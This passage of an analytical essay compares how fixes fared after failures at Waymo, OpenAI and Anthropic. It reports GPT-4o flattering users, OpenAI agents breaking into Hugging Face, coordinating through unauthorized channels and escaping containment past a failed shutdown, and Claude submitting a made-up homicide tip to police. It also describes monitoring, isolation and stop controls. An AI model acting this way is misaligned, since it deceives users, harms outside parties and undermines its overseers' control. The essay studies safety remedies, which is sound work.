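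As described, this repair is well scoped, because it sets the order of two rules only in the situation where they had clashed and still lets the cars make way for other vehicles. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 incidents, asked Waymo for a much blunter measure: keeping its cars off the road at the times when children are usually picked up and dropped off. On 24 November an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Keeping the cars away would have prevented violations at those times whatever the cause, but it would also have stopped all the harmless trips.

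The difference mattered on 12 January 2026, when another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin while children were getting on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

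On this account, the November update could have been working perfectly, because the car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer, not because it calculated that it was blocking the bus. To a parent at the bus stop, the two failures look the same, but preventing this one would take a different remedy, such as a better view for the remote worker or a rule that the car stays put while its own sensors detect a stop arm. It is also a real example of the weakness in "ask first", which is that the person asked can give the wrong answer, as the disk-space administrator might have done by typing "yes, delete it".

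In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the recall update. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the query isn't a finding that the remedy failed. It adds that the total number of incidents is hidden from public view, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

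Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it greatly reduced the rate, because the period after it was much longer. The fault was active for eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update, and nearly 51 weeks then passed before the query opened. If the update had cut the weekly rate by 80%, and NHTSA had counted incidents over both full periods, there would still have been about ten incidents afterwards for every eight before. Fleet size, school holidays and the number of buses with cameras would also affect these figures.

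The update didn't end the violations, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell whether it reduced them or fixed the fault it was written for. Waymo's clean record since March is mildly encouraging, but the company is the source for it, and a citation requires someone to have recorded the car and reported it. Any real improvement may also be due to something Waymo changed after November 2025.

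### OpenAI and the flattering update

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI started with the quickest remedy, changing the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which softened the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could undo the training because it had kept that version.

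OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. As with Waymo's two rules, the problem came from an interaction that testing each part separately didn't reveal.

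In its review, OpenAI names two things that could have stopped the release: a test for sycophancy, which its pre-launch checks lacked, and the misgivings of some expert testers, who had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI overrode the testers and launched, a decision its review calls "the wrong call".

The first of these counterfactuals does not depend on hindsight. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. A reviewer who did not know the outcome could have asked why no test covered sycophancy.

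The second is harder to judge. The testers' unease was vague, and some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Judging whether overriding them was a mistake at the time requires knowing how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, but its review doesn't include that comparison. If testers feel slightly uneasy about most updates, applying the lesson "we should've paid closer attention" would delay good releases as well as bad ones.

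OpenAI adopted both lessons. It started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which is a narrow remedy for a known problem. It also committed that concerns about personality, deception, reliability and other behaviour could block a launch, even if they rest on people's impressions and the measurements look good. This much broader commitment might catch a failure that has no test yet, but it leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever decides. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, which would bring in more cases before a full release.

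These rules apply to the people who release models. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also planned to change the model itself by refining its training and standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy.

The changes to training and to the release process need different tests. Lower sycophancy scores in later models would be some evidence that the new training works, as long as OpenAI hadn't trained on the test questions. They would be little evidence about the release process, because if a model was never sycophantic, the process had no problem to catch. The difficult case for the process is another update that users like but testers distrust. OpenAI published its review on 2 May, four days after it began the rollback, so the review contains plans but no results. The return to normal behaviour isn't evidence that the changes worked, because restoring the old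 model would have achieved that without any new rule.

### The 2026 agents

During tests in 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models went beyond their assigned tasks and used other organisations' computer systems without permission. The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI, found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents.

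OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a fix that OpenAI tried before the intrusion into Hugging Face. On 4 July, agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuilt service was in place on 8 July, and agents regained unauthorised internet access the same day.

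That first response dealt with the outage and the weakness behind it. Another team had seen an agent behaving in unauthorised ways in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't realise what this meant, and didn't know that the agents using the service would look for another way through.

The later review went further, partly because OpenAI compared runs as well as reconstructing the intrusion. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of all tasks, but 93% of those agents discussed with one another through unauthorised channels. This is good evidence that apparently impossible tasks contributed, which a reviewer who read only the log of the intrusion might have missed.

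OpenAI's changes fall into three groups.

| What OpenAI changed | Main remedies | What the review offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' own rules, through training | Rewards for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely; practice in refusing unauthorised instructions and keeping to the original task | The link with unsolved tasks; records of agents that dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead |
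| The agents' surroundings | More isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Reruns of the monitoring on records from the incident |
| The rules for staff | Clearer duties to report warning signs, and authority to stop a run; for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The missed warning in May |

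After the incident, OpenAI tested some of its counterfactuals and concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, its investigators had also used what they learned from the incident to make the monitoring better at spotting that kind of behaviour. If the version they tested included those improvements, the result may overstate how well the monitoring would detect the next incident. The review also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether the monitoring can distinguish this behaviour from harmless activity.

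OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it. ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce this tendency to less than a hundredth of its level without them. The comparison changed the instructions and the software together, so it can't separate their effects. OpenAI had also deliberately left out many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models were capable of. Putting them all back might make such tests safer but less informative.

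Within a month, on 20 September, an internal research model escaped another restricted training environment and the mechanism for shutting it down failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training its most capable models. The August remedies had therefore not made containment reliable. This doesn't mean that each of them had failed, because OpenAI was still introducing some of them in August and had warned that parts of its research needed further upgrades.

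After that, OpenAI moved further towards controlling the environment its models run in. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. It published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system automatically stops the job. When someone orders a halt to a research job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds.

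The automatic stop may matter more than the 35 seconds. Under the August rules, a person could spend half an hour deciding whether a severe alarm was real, and a faster switch doesn't shorten that. The automatic stop removes this delay, but only for the one condition the system can detect.

### Anthropic's missing prohibition

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A rule against entering real systems would have helped only if Claude had worked out that the systems were real, whereas correcting the connection would have prevented the harm whatever Claude believed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused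 some training and security tests while it made changes.

Anthropic also checked whether its list of incidents was complete. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of runs and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records that contained a fourth. A second search covered roughly 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search is a much better basis for a rule than a single run that happened to attract attention, although Claude may miss behaviour it doesn't recognise as wrong.

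In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, Anthropic sorted less serious cases into four categories and judged that they had minimal effect on the outside world. One of these cases shows how a list of rules can leave a gap. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude submitted the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

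Claude's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but according to Anthropic, they "did not rule out form submissions". Banning form submissions too would stop a lot of harmless browsing, because many websites treat a search box as a form. The ban also wouldn't cover a false report sent by email. "Don't give false information to real people" better addresses what was wrong with the tip, but to follow it, Claude would have to recognise when a made-up example task would reach real people.

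Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so Claude can't send a tip to the police during a test, whatever its instructions say or leave out. Anthropic will keep access off until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Both companies ended up disconnecting agents from the internet, OpenAI for training and Anthropic for internal evaluations. Safety engineers' action hierarchy would rank this well above a new instruction. However, the fix is limited to the laboratory, because a customer's agent that books travel or answers email needs the internet to do its job. For deployed agents, developers have to rely on permissions, monitoring and the agent's trained behaviour.

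Disconnection also makes the other remedies harder to evaluate. If OpenAI has no further escapes for a year, its agents may have learned to stop when a task looks impossible, or they may still be trying to get out and failing. To tell which, OpenAI would have to count attempts as well as escapes, or test the agents in a realistic imitation of the internet that they can safely misuse.

### What can four cases show?

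These four cases show that a fix can work for one cause while the same kind of harm returns through another. The Austin bus incident in January 2026 is the clearest example, if the NTSB's preliminary account is right. OpenAI's rebuilt service is another example, because agents could still find a new weakness after the known one was closed.

These four cases can't show how often fixes fail. Regulators and journalists follow up a fix when something goes wrong again, so a fix that works is less likely to leave a public record. All four cases became well known because the original failures were serious, and the Waymo and OpenAI cases also because later problems followed. Concluding from two out of four cases that half of all fixes fail would be the same mistake as writing a rule from failures alone.

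The cases are also poor evidence on whether it is better to change an agent's rules or its surroundings. Waymo reordered its software's priorities, while OpenAI changed training, isolation, monitoring and staff procedures within a few months. The problems were different, and nobody withheld one remedy to measure the effect of another. The developers wrote most of the records themselves, and chose which counterfactuals to test and which numbers to publish.

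A fairer comparison would need the number of miles or runs before and after each fix, and the cause of each later failure. NHTSA's query may eventually supply some of this for Waymo, because it is meant to find out why cars kept passing school buses after the update.
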